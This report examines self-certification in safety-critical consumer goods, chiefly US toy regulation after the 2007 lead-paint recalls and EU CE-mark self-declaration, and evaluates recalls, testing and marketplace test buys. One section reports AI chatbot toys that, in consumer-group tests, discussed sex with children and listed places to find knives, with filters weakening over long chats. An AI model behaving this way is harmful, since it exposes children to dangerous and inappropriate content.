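# The track record of self-certification in safety-critical consumer technology, and what it predicts for frontier AI

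## What self-certification is and why it might work or fail

Self-certification means that the maker or seller of a product itself declares that the product meets a standard. In the United States, for example, a car company certifies on a label on each vehicle that it complies with federal safety standards, and no official has to approve the vehicle before sale. Trade officials call this a supplier's declaration of conformity, or first-party certification. Governments rely on it for many consumer goods, including some that can kill people. The developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also do much of the vouching for the safety of their own products, so the record of older industries is relevant to them.

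### Who vouches for the product

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). It defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils stated requirements, and sorts it by who does the work. In first-party assessment, the assessor is the provider of the product. In second-party assessment, the assessor is someone with a user's interest, such as an aircraft manufacturer that inspects the parts it buys. In third-party assessment, the assessor is a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first-party.

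ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for third parties and call a maker's own statement a "declaration". The American car industry still uses the term "self-certification", which is a contradiction under those definitions, but its meaning is clear enough. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.

A second standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), gives general requirements for suppliers' declarations in any sector. A declaration carries no legal guarantee by itself, so legislators have to attach one. The EU's toy safety directive (2009) does this by making manufacturers responsible for a toy's compliance when they draw up the declaration behind its CE mark.

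Government approval works differently, because a regulator decides before the product goes on sale. ISO/IEC list regulators among the bodies that may act as second parties, because they represent consumers. *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a staff paper of the US International Trade Commission (Johnson, 2008), groups them with third parties instead, but the classification matters little. Under delegated approval, the state still requires a decision before sale but lets another body make it. Johnson mentions countries where designated certifiers approve computer and telecommunications equipment without involving the regulator. If the delegates are the maker's own employees, the arrangement comes close to self-certification, although they act on the state's authority.

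With voluntary industry codes, it also matters who wrote the requirement and whether anyone has to meet it. An oil company that declares that its motor oil is a certain grade is certifying itself against a voluntary standard that an engineering society wrote. A company can also write its own code and declare that it complies, but if the code requires little, even a true declaration can give a buyer very little information.

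The regimes with the best evidence differ in how far they depend on the maker's word:

| Regime | Who vouches for the product | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | The manufacturer | Pure self-certification |
| Toys, Europe | The manufacturer, except where existing standards do not cover the toy's risks | Self-certification as the general rule |
| Toys, United States | The manufacturer or importer; since a 2008 law, on the basis of tests by an outside laboratory | Self-certification before the change, a hybrid since |
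| Health apps | The developer, often against no fixed standard | Pure self-certification, in a loose form |
| Organic food | A certifier that the farm pays | Third-party certification |
| The FDA's software pilot | The US Food and Drug Administration, which appraised the company | A hybrid with government approval |

Organic food and the FDA pilot are therefore points of comparison that help show what changes when someone other than the maker does the checking, or when the check covers the company instead of the product.

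### Why regulators accept the maker's word

Outside approval takes time and money. Fliess, Gonzales and Schonfeld (2008), in a study for the OECD, cite a 1989–90 survey in which telecommunications equipment suppliers reported average waits of more than 130 days in several European countries. Johnson quotes a 2002 OECD estimate that a typical information technology product had a life cycle of 12 to 18 months, so a 130-day wait would use up roughly a quarter to a third of it. Companies also pay testing fees, and one that exports to several countries may have to pay for much the same test in each.

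Some evidence suggests that these costs were real. Between 1985 and the early 2000s, the EU replaced differing national rules with makers' declarations for some telecommunications equipment, machinery and low-risk medical devices. Fliess and colleagues compared imports of these products with imports of similar products outside the scheme, and with trade in three countries that had not made the switch. They found that the change increased exports of low-risk medical devices by 79% among developing countries that already sold them to the EU. The researchers treat the size of the effect as indicative only, and their results for machinery were partly contradictory. Savings shrink where customers insist on a private quality mark, or where a maker keeps paying an outside laboratory because it fears lawsuits.

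This evidence does not show whether the extra imports were safe. Fliess and colleagues note that some manufacturers may have declared compliance without verifying anything and used the savings to undercut their rivals. They found no official records suggesting that this was common in the three sectors. That is weak reassurance, because authorities that seldom tested products would have had few such records either way.

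The better argument for self-certification is that the maker knows the design and the materials, and usually hears first when something breaks. A laboratory testing a product for approval looks for the faults listed in the standard and has no particular reason to look for others. Drawing on a Canadian government study, Johnson points out that American law requires car companies to report any safety defect, including those that no standard covers. Johnson concludes that self-certification with strong checks after sale could make products safer than approval before sale would, but gives no injury figures to support this. Johnson also quotes the economist Alan Sykes, who argues that because the maker's declaration is the cheapest method, it is "to be preferred except when it cannot be trusted".

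### Why buyers need a label at all

The maker's knowledge also makes a false declaration possible. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was the used-car market, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

Suppose car quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so there would be plenty of trade if buyers could see x. But they cannot, so all cars must sell at a single price, p. Owners sell only cars they value at p or less. The cars on offer therefore have an average quality of p/2, and a buyer values the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because owners then withdraw the best of the remaining cars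 and the average quality falls again, so nobody trades at any price.

Real markets rarely collapse completely, but the same mechanism applies to safety. A toy company that pays extra for lead-free paint can't charge more for its toys if parents can't tell them from the others. Akerlof counted the loss of honest sellers who leave the market as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the harm to cheated buyers.

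Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name gives customers "a means of retaliation" because they can stop buying the brand. A safety label can also help by distinguishing safe goods from unsafe ones, but only if it is harder for the makers of unsafe goods to get. Otherwise, the sellers with the most to gain from the label are those whose products would look worst without it. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can recreate the lemons problem among goods that carry a lightly checked label.

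Customers also have to find out about a problem before they can retaliate. They can inspect clothes before buying them, and they learn about a wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) deals with a harder case, products whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and colleagues) credits Darby and Karni with introducing the term "credence good" for such products. Lead paint on a toy is an example, because a child may play with the toy for years and the parents may never connect a later problem with it. Organic carrots are another, because they look and taste much like other carrots. For these goods, the threat to buy elsewhere is close to empty unless somebody else, such as a regulator or a journalist who can pay for laboratory tests, checks the quality.

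### When cheating pays

The maker's incentive fits in one line. Cheating pays when

**money saved > probability of being caught × loss if caught**

The loss includes any fine, recall costs, damages paid to injured people and lost sales. "Cheating" covers skipping a test as well as knowingly selling a dangerous product.

In an example with invented figures, a well-known toy brand could save $2 million on a line of toys by using cheaper paint and skipping the tests. There is a 10% chance of discovery, in which case the company would pay a $5 million fine, $15 million for the recall and $20 million in damages. It would also lose $60 million in sales across its whole range, because parents would stop trusting the name. The total loss would be $100 million, so the expected loss is $10 million, five times the saving, and the brand does better by being honest.

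Now suppose the authorities rarely test toys, so the chance of discovery is 1%. The expected loss falls to $1 million, and even the famous brand can expect to profit from cheating. With these numbers, it would break even at a 2% chance of discovery.

An anonymous seller on an online marketplace might save $20,000 (an invented figure) by skipping the same tests, also with a 10% chance of discovery. If caught, the seller closes the account and opens another under a new name. It pays no fine and has no reputation to lose, so its expected loss is zero even if discovery is certain. More inspection deters this seller only if inspectors can seize the stock or the law holds someone with money liable. Many real companies fall somewhere between these two cases, including those too small to pay for the harm they could cause.

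The inequality is a simplification because it assumes that someone at the company decides to cheat, with a fair idea of the odds. A false declaration can also come from ignorance, as when a supplier switches to a different paint without telling anyone. Penalties still help in that case, but only by giving the maker a reason to check. Also, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs may not care much about a recall three years away, even if the company should.

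Still, it explains what regulators ask for when they consider relying on declarations. Market surveillance, meaning checks on products already on sale or arriving at the border, raises the chance of discovery, while liability law and the power to order recalls raise the loss. A policy brief by ECIPE (2022), a Brussels think tank, describes first-party assessment as usual for lower-risk products and dependent on surveillance after sale. Factors other than risk also matter. The United States relies on self-certification for cars, which are dangerous, and Johnson attributes this to a well-developed system of checks and penalties.

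The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, requires electrical equipment to be approved by testing laboratories that it recognises. The European Commission asked it to accept suppliers' declarations instead, and OSHA invited public comment on the idea in 2008 (OSHA, 2010). It refused in December 2010. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*, the agency had seen no compelling evidence for the change and lacked the powers that such a system needs, including recalls and bans. Without those powers, it might have caught a false declaration but been unable to impose much of a loss on the company behind it.

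### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of real safety is a fall in injuries and deaths, but a fall can take years to show up in the data and can have many causes. Fewer children may get hurt by toys because the toys improved, or because families had fewer children. The most informative comparisons are between similar products under different rules, or between the same product before and after a rule changed. Comparing companies that chose a label with companies that did not is much less informative, since the two groups probably differed to begin with.

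Independent tests are quicker. A laboratory buys products from ordinary shops and checks them against the standard. The failure rate it finds depends on how it chose the sample, since inspectors who pick suspicious-looking goods will find a higher rate than the one among all products on sale. A pass shows only that the product meets the standard, which may not cover the fault that matters.

Label gaming means displaying a label, or technically meeting its requirements, without delivering the safety or quality it stands for. Investigators can detect it by buying products covertly, so that the seller cannot prepare a special sample, or by checking a certificate with the laboratory named on it. Both methods tend to undercount label gaming because they miss the better forgeries. A false certificate also does not prove that the product is dangerous, since some sellers forge paperwork for toys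 that would have passed the tests.

Recall totals are the easiest figures to find, but they are also the easiest to misread, because they depend on both how many products are unsafe and how many of those an agency finds. Johnson reports that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had recalled more than 1,500 products since its creation in 1973, and that companies had recalled another 2,300 that violated its standards. Those totals could reflect a dangerous market or an active agency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 unsafe toy models are on sale and an agency finds 5% of them, which leads to 50 recalls. The next year there are only 800 unsafe models, but the agency has doubled its staff and finds 10%, which leads to 80 recalls. Recalls have risen by 60% even though the number of unsafe models has fallen by 20%. An agency that stopped looking could report almost no recalls. A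 more useful figure is the share of randomly chosen products that fail a test, but few authorities collect it regularly, because random sampling spends most of a small budget on products that pass.

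## Toys in the United States: compulsory laboratory tests after the 2007 recalls

Until 2008, the main American toy safety standard was voluntary, and toy companies vouched for their own products. Congress then made the standard compulsory and required makers and importers to support their safety claims with tests by outside laboratories. Toy recalls fell by more than 80% in five years, but nearly all of that drop came before the government enforced most of the testing requirements.

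### How lead paint got into the toys

ASTM International, a private standards body, published the voluntary standard for toys, F963. A few rules were already law, including a ban on lead paint, so the toys that caused the 2007 scandal were illegal when they went on sale. But nobody outside the company had to test a toy before it was sold.

On 2 August 2007, Mattel, the maker of Barbie and Fisher-Price toys, announced its first big recall, of 1.5 million toys across 83 models. The toys contained a lead pigment that Mattel had not approved, according to *Fisher-Price toys recalled worldwide*, a report in the plastics trade press. IndustryWeek's *How The Mattel Fiasco Really Happened* traces the pigment to Dongxing, a Chinese paint company that ran short of yellow colorant in April and bought 500 kilos from a supplier it had found on the internet. The supplier sent fake papers describing the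 colorant as lead-free, and Dongxing did not notice the forgery. Its customer, the toy factory Lee Der, decided not to test what it received. Production of the affected toys ran for about 11 weeks.

According to *Mattel, Inc* (Vahrenwald, 2018), a European toy retailer eventually discovered the lead, which the manufacturer had missed.

In a second case that September, Mattel recalled about 675,000 Barbie accessories. One of its contractors had subcontracted the painting of small toy pets and furniture to two other firms, which used uncertified paint, according to Times Higher Education's *Mattel Recalls 800,000 Lead-Tainted Toys*. Mattel had a list of approved paint suppliers, but some trusted vendors had bought from cheaper suppliers instead. A Mattel executive denied that the company had pushed vendors to save money, in remarks quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Mattel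 shifts into crisis mode after quality problems*.

Mattel recalled more than 20 million toys in August and September 2007. *Unsafe For Children* (Hoyt, Lee and Tseng, 2008) says more than 85% of them were recalled because of magnets that could come loose, although the paint got most of the attention. That was a design fault, so carelessness in Chinese factories does not explain it, and Mattel's knowledge of its own designs had not prevented it.

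### What the 2008 Act requires

President Bush signed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act on 14 August 2008. It made the F963 standard mandatory from February 2009. It also limited lead in paint to 90 parts per million and banned certain phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, above 1,000 parts per million. The limit for lead in the material itself fell in steps to 100 parts per million in 2011.

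Before selling a painted plastic truck for small children, an importer must now send samples to a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, has accepted for the tests the truck needs. The samples must match the product on sale in every way that matters. The laboratory measures lead and phthalates and checks for hazards such as sharp edges and small parts that could choke a child. If the truck passes, the importer writes a Children's Product Certificate, which lists the rules that apply and where and when the tests took place. Passing the tests is not a defence if the trucks on sale break the rules.

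CPSC's *Third Party Testing for Certain Children's Products; Toys* (2011) describes three kinds of laboratory:

- Independent laboratories, which no manufacturer of the products they test and no government controls. There were 606 of them in September 2025.
- "Firewalled" laboratories, which belong to a manufacturer and test its products behind safeguards against pressure from the owner. There were 37.
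- Government laboratories, which a state owns or controls at least in part, and which may be foreign. There were 59.

All the testing laboratories need accreditation from a recognised body. Firewalled laboratories come closest to self-certification, since the maker's own staff can do the testing. Europe chose to keep the maker's own declaration for most toys.

The Act made many other changes, including stronger civil penalties and a public database of incidents, according to Consumer Federation of America's *10th Anniversary of Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* (2018), so it is hard to credit any single part of the law with what happened next.

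### Why toy recalls fell

CPSC's *Global System of Toy Safety Works to Keep Kids Safe* (2013) gives the agency's own count. A fiscal year runs from October to September. The last column shows the main outside tests the agency was enforcing for toys at the time.

| Fiscal year | Toy recalls | Of which for lead | Main outside tests enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 172 | 19 | None |
| 2009 | 50 | 14 | Lead paint and small parts, from part-way through the year |
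| 2010 | 46 | 3 | Lead paint and small parts |
| 2011 | 34 | 4 | Lead paint and small parts |
| 2012 | 38 | 3 | The same, plus the F963 toy standard and total lead content, from the start of 2012 |
| 2013 | 31 | 0 | As in 2012 |

The gap in the last column arose because the CPSC suspended many of the testing requirements in February 2009. Cristal Standards' *CPSC Stay Of Enforcement Of Testing And Certification Requirements* (2009) lists the tests for F963, phthalates and total lead content among those suspended. Toys still had to meet the limits, but companies did not yet need an outside laboratory to confirm that they did. The agency enforced the outside testing requirement for F963 only for toys made after 31 December 2011. Annual recalls fell by 141 by 2013, and 138 of that drop had happened by the end of 2011.

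The lead paint tests started early enough to have helped, but the figures for lead recalls are inconsistent. The 2013 series has 19 lead recalls of toys in fiscal 2008. CPSC (2009) had reported 85 for calendar 2008, and 14 for 2009 up to mid-November. The 2008 figures probably differ because the agency changed what it counted and because they cover different months. Consumers Union's *Still Not Safe* (2008) found 121 lead recalls in fiscal 2008, almost all of toys and other children's products.

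Toy recalls for hazards other than lead fell by more than two-thirds between 2008 and 2009 on both of the agency's counts, from 153 to 36 by fiscal year and from 77 to 24 by calendar year. Small-parts tests may account for some of the drop, but no compulsory outside test was in force for most other toy hazards.

Voluntary testing could account for more. Consumers Union reported that Walmart and Toys "R" Us had tightened the testing they demanded from suppliers before the new limits took effect, and that manufacturers were "scrambling" to test their products in time. If so, outside laboratories may have prevented some recalls before the law required their use. Companies may have acted partly because the law was coming and partly because they feared a repeat of the 2007 recalls.

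Consumers Union calculated that Mattel, Fisher-Price and RC2 recalled nearly 20 million toys in 2007 but fewer than 500,000 in fiscal 2008, before any of the compulsory tests began. A few enormous recalls account for most of the 2007 figure, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. In fiscal 2008, three chains of dollar stores recalled almost 3 million cheap products, more than three times as many as a year earlier. This fits the idea that public scandal disciplines famous brands more than sellers of cheap, obscure goods.

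Port checks also make the fall in recalls harder to interpret, because a toy stopped at the border is never recalled. The CPSC and customs officers stopped more than 9.8 million units of about 3,000 different toys in the five years to 2013. Recalls may therefore have fallen partly because the agency caught bad toys earlier, rather than because factories made fewer of them.

People with a stake in the law disagree about what explains the figures. A blogger at the toy company Learning Resources, a critic of the Act, argued in *CPSIA Updated Toy Recall Data* (2009) that companies had simply been "ignoring or being ignorant of the law", and that scrutiny had fixed the problem. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies, who supported the Act, credit the mandatory standard and its tests with much of an 89% fall in toy recalls between 2007 and 2017. The CPSC's 2009 release lists port enforcement,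 cooperation with other countries, consumer awareness and industry compliance as causes, without estimating how much each contributed.

A good study could compare recalls before and after each of the staggered dates. If outside tests were the main cause, recalls for lead paint and small parts should have dropped first, and recalls for other F963 hazards only after 2011. The totals above do not fit that pattern, which suggests that the tests contributed modestly to the initial fall, and that the scandal, clearer rules and closer inspection contributed more. The tests may matter more for keeping recalls low since then, as companies' memories of 2007 have faded, but recall totals are not enough to show whether they do.

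Injury figures are little help in judging whether the tests made toys safer. Emergency rooms treated an estimated 152,000 toy-related injuries among children in 2005 and 192,000 in 2012, while recalls fell. Many of these children fell off scooters or were hit by a toy that a sibling threw, which no laboratory test would prevent. Lead harms children slowly and rarely sends them to an emergency room.

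### How often anyone checks the certificates

*Consumer Product Safety Commission* (January 2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how well the system works now. About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the United States in fiscal 2024. The CPSC had staff at 23 of the country's 328 ports.

Its inspectors carried out 51,893 ordinary port examinations that year, plus 13,966 of shipments worth less than $800. That makes 65,859 examinations for 140 million shipments of children's products, or about 1 in 2,100. The true share is lower, because the examinations covered all kinds of consumer products.

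The chance of an examination also differs greatly between sellers. About 137 million of the shipments were low-value parcels, and at most 1 in 9,800 of those was examined. Among the remaining 3 million or so larger shipments, the rate could be as high as 1 in 60. At that rate, a brand that sends 40 such shipments a year would have about an even chance that inspectors open at least one, if they chose at random. An anonymous seller who posts single toys to American homes is very unlikely to have one examined.

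Inspectors use customs data to pick out suspicious cargo, and they examined 92% of the shipments that a national targeting centre had flagged as high-risk. A dangerous shipment is therefore more likely to be found than these averages suggest, provided the data are good enough to identify it. The data on low-value parcels often weren't, because until August 2025 importers could leave out the codes that identify the goods.

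Products with certificates do seem to be safer. GAO cites a 2018 CPSC study in which shipments without a certificate were five times more likely to violate the rules. But careful importers probably both keep their paperwork in order and buy better toys.

Since 8 July 2026, the agency has required importers to file the main details of their certificates electronically before their goods enter the country (CPSC, 2026). In January 2027, the requirement extends to goods that pass through foreign-trade zones. American manufacturers are exempt. Electronic filing should help inspectors find importers who have no certificates, but it could make a certificate a weaker sign of safety, since a dishonest importer can enter false details. GAO found that the agency had no plan for checking whether the information was accurate, and recommended that it write one.

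The CPSC scrutinizes the laboratories less than one might expect. It checks whether products tested at a firewalled laboratory have broken the rules before, but it doesn't do this for independent and government laboratories, which make up 665 of the 702. But both laboratories that lost their approval in 2022 were independent. One had issued false test reports, and the other had put a different laboratory's address and emblem on hundreds of reports. Information from outsiders prompted 19 of the agency's 21 investigations of laboratories between 2014 and August 2025.

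Independent laboratories still depend on manufacturers for their fees, a conflict of interest whose effects researchers have tested experimentally in other industries. The CPSC already has some data that could help it detect those effects. Its 2018 study found higher violation rates among products tested by certain laboratories. Those laboratories may have been lax, or may just have had riskier customers, but the agency could use the rates to decide which laboratories to investigate.

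The limits may also be out of date. The Act requires the CPSC to review its lead limits at least every five years and to lower them if that is technically feasible. The agency has never done so, although the paint limit dates from 2009. Officials blamed a lack of resources. The CPSC had funding for 534 staff in 2025 and proposed 459 for 2026.

Violations involving toxic substances in children's products fell between 2014 and 2024, but CPSC officials told GAO that they could not definitively explain why. Possible reasons included better compliance, changes in staffing, and smaller shipments, which may contain too few items to test. Dangerous toys still get through. In November 2026, the online retailer SHEIN recalled baby rattles that violated the ban on small parts, a hazard that outside laboratories have had to test for since 2009.

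### The cost to small toy makers

Small companies complained that the tests would put them out of business. A laboratory charges about the same to test a design no matter how many copies the maker sells. If the fee were $500, testing would add one cent to the cost of each toy in a run of 50,000, but $10 to each toy in a run of 50. A carpenter who makes ten kinds of wooden animal has to pay the fee ten times, even though carpenters had nothing to do with the 2007 recalls.

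The government relaxed the testing requirements in several stages. The CPSC exempted some materials, such as untreated wood and natural-fibre textiles, from lead-content testing. In December 2009, it adopted an interim policy on testing components, according to Crowell & Moring's *CPSC Votes To Extend Stay Of Certification and Third Party Testing Requirements*. Testing a tin of paint once is much cheaper than testing every toy painted with it.

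Congress went further in August 2011 and allowed companies with no more than $1 million in annual sales to skip outside tests for most of the toy standard on any product if they make no more than 7,500 units of it a year. These companies still need an outside laboratory to test for lead paint and small parts, and their toys must meet every limit. For the other hazards, the smallest makers have returned to something close to self-certification.

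Exempting small makers from some outside tests is a sensible compromise, since a small run exposes fewer children and the remaining tests cover two of the best-known dangers. Regulators could also compare these makers with larger ones to see what outside tests add, although a carpenter and a plastics factory differ in many other ways.

### Toys that talk

A toy can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way the standard does not cover. The CPSC's 2011 list of F963 tests includes stuffing, sharp points, cords, magnets, jaw entrapment and sound-producing toys. The tests for sound-producing toys concern noise, and none of the tests on the list covers what a toy says to a child.

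That became a practical problem when companies started putting AI chatbots into toys. *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the annual toy safety report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of four such toys. Some discussed sex in detail or gave advice on where to find matches and knives. The report also says toys overall are much safer than in past decades, so the group is not claiming that the old rules failed to address the hazards they were written for.

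Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, was one of the worst offenders. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI, whose technology FoloToy had used, suspended the company for violating its policies. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). No law required this outside testing, but it worked in this case, probably because the publicity led to FoloToy losing its supplier and its sales.

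Alilo, which sells a talking plastic bunny for children as young as 3, promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 findings, but the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again the next year. A $120 toy panda from another company gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asked only a few questions might have passed them. A separate assessment by Common Sense Media in January 2026 found more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026).

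The supply chain for AI toys has some of the weaknesses of Mattel's. The AI company relies on the toy maker to make the product safe, and parents rely on both. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, by da Costa, reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys running on AI models whose developers did not intend them for children, and that large AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card.

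Regulators can extend a standard once they know about a hazard. The CPSC did this in 2025 for water beads, which swell when wet, after reviewing reports of injuries and finding F963 inadequate. Chatbot toys are harder to regulate, partly because some sellers are vague about who the toys are for. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted them for children as young as 3 while setting the age range at 16 to 18. The Act requires outside tests only for products intended mainly for children 12 or younger, so these sellers might argue that even the ordinary tests do not apply.

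In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), on the blog toynews-online.biz, reports that California plans to pause sales of such toys from 1 January. Any laboratory that tests these toys will first need a standard for what a toy may say to a three-year-old and how long a tester must keep talking to it.

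## Toys in Europe: the maker's own declaration and the CE mark

In the European Union, the maker of a toy usually assesses it, signs a declaration that it meets EU law and puts the CE mark on it without outside review. Only about 3% of toys go through an official third-party assessment. The declaration seems to be some evidence of safety when it comes from a company that the authorities can find and punish. It is very weak evidence for the unbranded toys that distant sellers offer through online marketplaces. Most of these toys turn out to be unsafe when somebody tests them.

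### From safety assessment to CE mark

Suppose a company wants to sell a wooden baby rattle in Europe. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009), it has to take four steps:

1. The company assesses the rattle's chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards, and how far a child would be exposed to them. It has to consider whether a bead could come loose and choke a baby, for example.
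2. It checks the rattle against harmonised standards, which are technical standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. If these cover all the relevant safety requirements and the company has followed them completely, it can do the whole check itself.
3. It compiles a technical file containing the safety assessment and the other evidence that the rattle complies.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the rattle or its packaging.

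The CE mark is therefore the maker's own claim, although a shopper could easily take it for an official seal of approval.

The company must get a third-party assessment if no harmonised standard covers the toy's risks, if the EU has published the standard with a restriction, or if the company has not followed the standard in full. It must also get one if it thinks the toy's design or purpose calls for an outside check. A notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to do these assessments, examines a specimen of the toy and evaluates the company's hazard analysis. It must review any certificate it issues at least every five years, and sooner if the materials or the manufacturing process change. Few toys are assessed this way because, as the European Commission (2008) noted, harmonised standards cover virtually all toys.

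An authority that suspects a toy can demand the technical file, normally within 30 days. If the maker does not supply it, the authority can order a test by a notified body at the maker's expense. This power is useful against a company with an office in the EU, but a seller on another continent can ignore the demand.

### Why the EU twice rejected compulsory outside tests

The toy recalls of 2007 damaged confidence in the CE mark as well as in American toy companies. Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to ensure that the mark guaranteed compliance with EU law, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. The consumer groups ANEC and BEUC argued for independent tests of some kinds of toy and pointed out that the United States was also moving toward independent testing. A study published by the European Parliament (2008) described compulsory third-party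 testing as a key question in drafting the new directive.

The Commission decided against it. Notified bodies put the average cost of an examination at between €400 and €1,000 per type of toy, and the Commission also expected delays and disputes about which toys the rule covered. Another objection was that a notified body examines only a prototype, and such a test would indeed have missed the bad pigment that later got into Mattel's toys. ANEC/BEUC saw the same problem as a reason to add checks, citing a study that recommended regular factory audits in addition to the tests.

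The Commission also argued that companies that did not test their toys properly would probably not go to a notified body either, so the burden would fall only on "honest" companies.

Compulsory outside testing came up again when the European Commission prepared to replace the directive. Its *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2023) considered requiring it for toys for children under three, toys designed to go in the mouth, and chemical toys such as slime and finger paint. This would have raised the share of new toys going to notified bodies from 3% to about 20%. In a public consultation, 83% of consumer and environmental groups and about 75% of public authorities supported the idea, while 75% of industry respondents opposed it.

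The direct cost was modest. The Commission estimated the administrative burden at €4,000 for a new toy model that the maker certified and €4,500 for one that went to a notified body. It put the total increase at €7.8 million a year, or roughly €100 for each of the 78,702 new toy models that reach the EU market annually. Companies might have been hurt more by waiting four to six months to sell each affected toy, especially if they missed the Christmas season.

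The Commission rejected the option mainly because it expected little benefit, arguing that rogue traders who already ignored the rules would ignore this one too. That prediction is plausible, since a seller who makes up a declaration can also make up a test certificate. The argument is weaker for careless or inexperienced makers who mean to comply, because an outside laboratory could catch their mistakes.

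### What test buyers found on marketplaces

For *The online toy safety gap* (2025), Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association of established toy makers, investigated toys sold by rogue traders. Its staff bought toys from the first pages of search results on AliExpress, Amazon Marketplace, Cdiscount, Fruugo, Joom, Shein and Temu, and sent 70 to an accredited laboratory for testing. All 70 were unbranded or from unknown brands, and all came from sellers outside the EU.

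Of the 70 toys, 67 (96%) broke EU rules and 60 (86%) had serious safety faults. The second figure matters more, because a toy can break the rules just by lacking an address. Twenty-six toys contained or shed small parts that could choke a child, and seven gave children access to the batteries. Parts of one rattle had broken off in the post. Basic laboratory tests would have identified all these faults, and many came from the design rather than from a flaw in a single sample, so it is unlikely that most of the makers had tested their toys carefully.

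The association had run a similar exercise a year earlier. Toy Industries of Europe's *Data insights* (2024) reports an 80% failure rate among 102 toys from ten marketplaces, including some toys from sellers inside the EU. In 2025, the buyers returned to the same platforms and bought ten toys that looked identical to ones that had failed in 2024, and all ten failed.

They also bought three toy giraffes that looked like one listed on Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products. A marketplace had removed the listed giraffe because its suction cups could come off and choke a child. The three lookalikes came from different platforms, apparently with different sellers and manufacturers, and their suction cups came off too.

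Those 13 toys make the overall result look slightly worse than it should, because the buyers had good reason to expect them to fail. If the total of 70 includes all of them, then 47 of the other 57 toys (82%) were unsafe.

The choice of toys is a more serious limitation. Toy Industries of Europe, which represents companies that compete with marketplace sellers, bought the toys for the tests and left out branded ones. The tests therefore cannot show how safe marketplace toys are on average, or that branded toys are safer.

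### Who answers for a toy from abroad

On paper, EU law deals with distant sellers by requiring every toy to have an "EU responsible person". This is a business in the EU that must verify that a technical file and a declaration exist, and tell the authorities if it believes the toy is dangerous.

Eight responsible persons accounted for 38 of the toys in the 2025 sample, and all 38 had safety faults. Five online listings named no responsible person. Another 20 toys had no responsible person's name or address on the product or packaging, and in 11 cases the listing and the product named different ones. Some of the addresses appeared to be private homes. Marketplaces must make these details available to shoppers, but Toy Industries of Europe points out that they don't have to check that the address is accurate or that the person has agreed to the role.

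The sellers' documents were not much better. One seller of light-up "trick thumbs" had posted three certificates, two of them identical. They seemed to cover a different product from a different factory, and the tests they listed were not the electrical tests that the toy later failed. A declaration for a toy fish was dated November 2020 but cited a 2021 version of a standard. It covered more than 50 item numbers and omitted the electrical safety standard, which the fish failed. The association examined only a few documents, so it could not say how common these problems are.

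Official checks suggest that missing details are common on other products too. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products in 2026 and found that 42% lacked required information. The marketplaces did much better on their own duties. The share that had registered with the EU's alert portal and named a contact for the authorities rose from 53% to 91% in a year. Registering is easier than making safe toys, but marketplaces such as Amazon are also easier for the authorities to find.

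### Other tests, and toys from ordinary shops

Three other sets of tests give context for the trade association's results. Which?, a British consumer organisation that does not sell toys, published *Over 90% of toys we bought from online marketplaces 'illegal' to sell* (2024). The European Commission has published results from official inspections. The environmental group GLOBAL 2000 and the Upper Austrian Chamber of Labour tested toys from both shops and websites, according to APA-OTS's *Kinderspielzeug im Test* (2026).

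| Source | Toys tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Industries of Europe, 2025 | 70 unbranded toys from marketplace sellers outside the EU | 86% unsafe |
| Toy Industries of Europe, 2024 | 102 unbranded toys from marketplace sellers inside and outside the EU | 80% unsafe |
| European Commission, joint official tests in 2021 | Plastic toys bought online from outside the EU | 84% failed safety requirements |
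| Which?, 2024 | 23 toys from online marketplaces | 52% unsafe |
| European Commission, inspections from 2016 to May 2022 | Toys of all kinds that authorities chose for in-depth checks | 43% broke the rules, more than half of them on safety |
| APA-OTS, 2026 | 19 toys from shops and websites, tested for hazardous chemicals only | None broke the toy directive |

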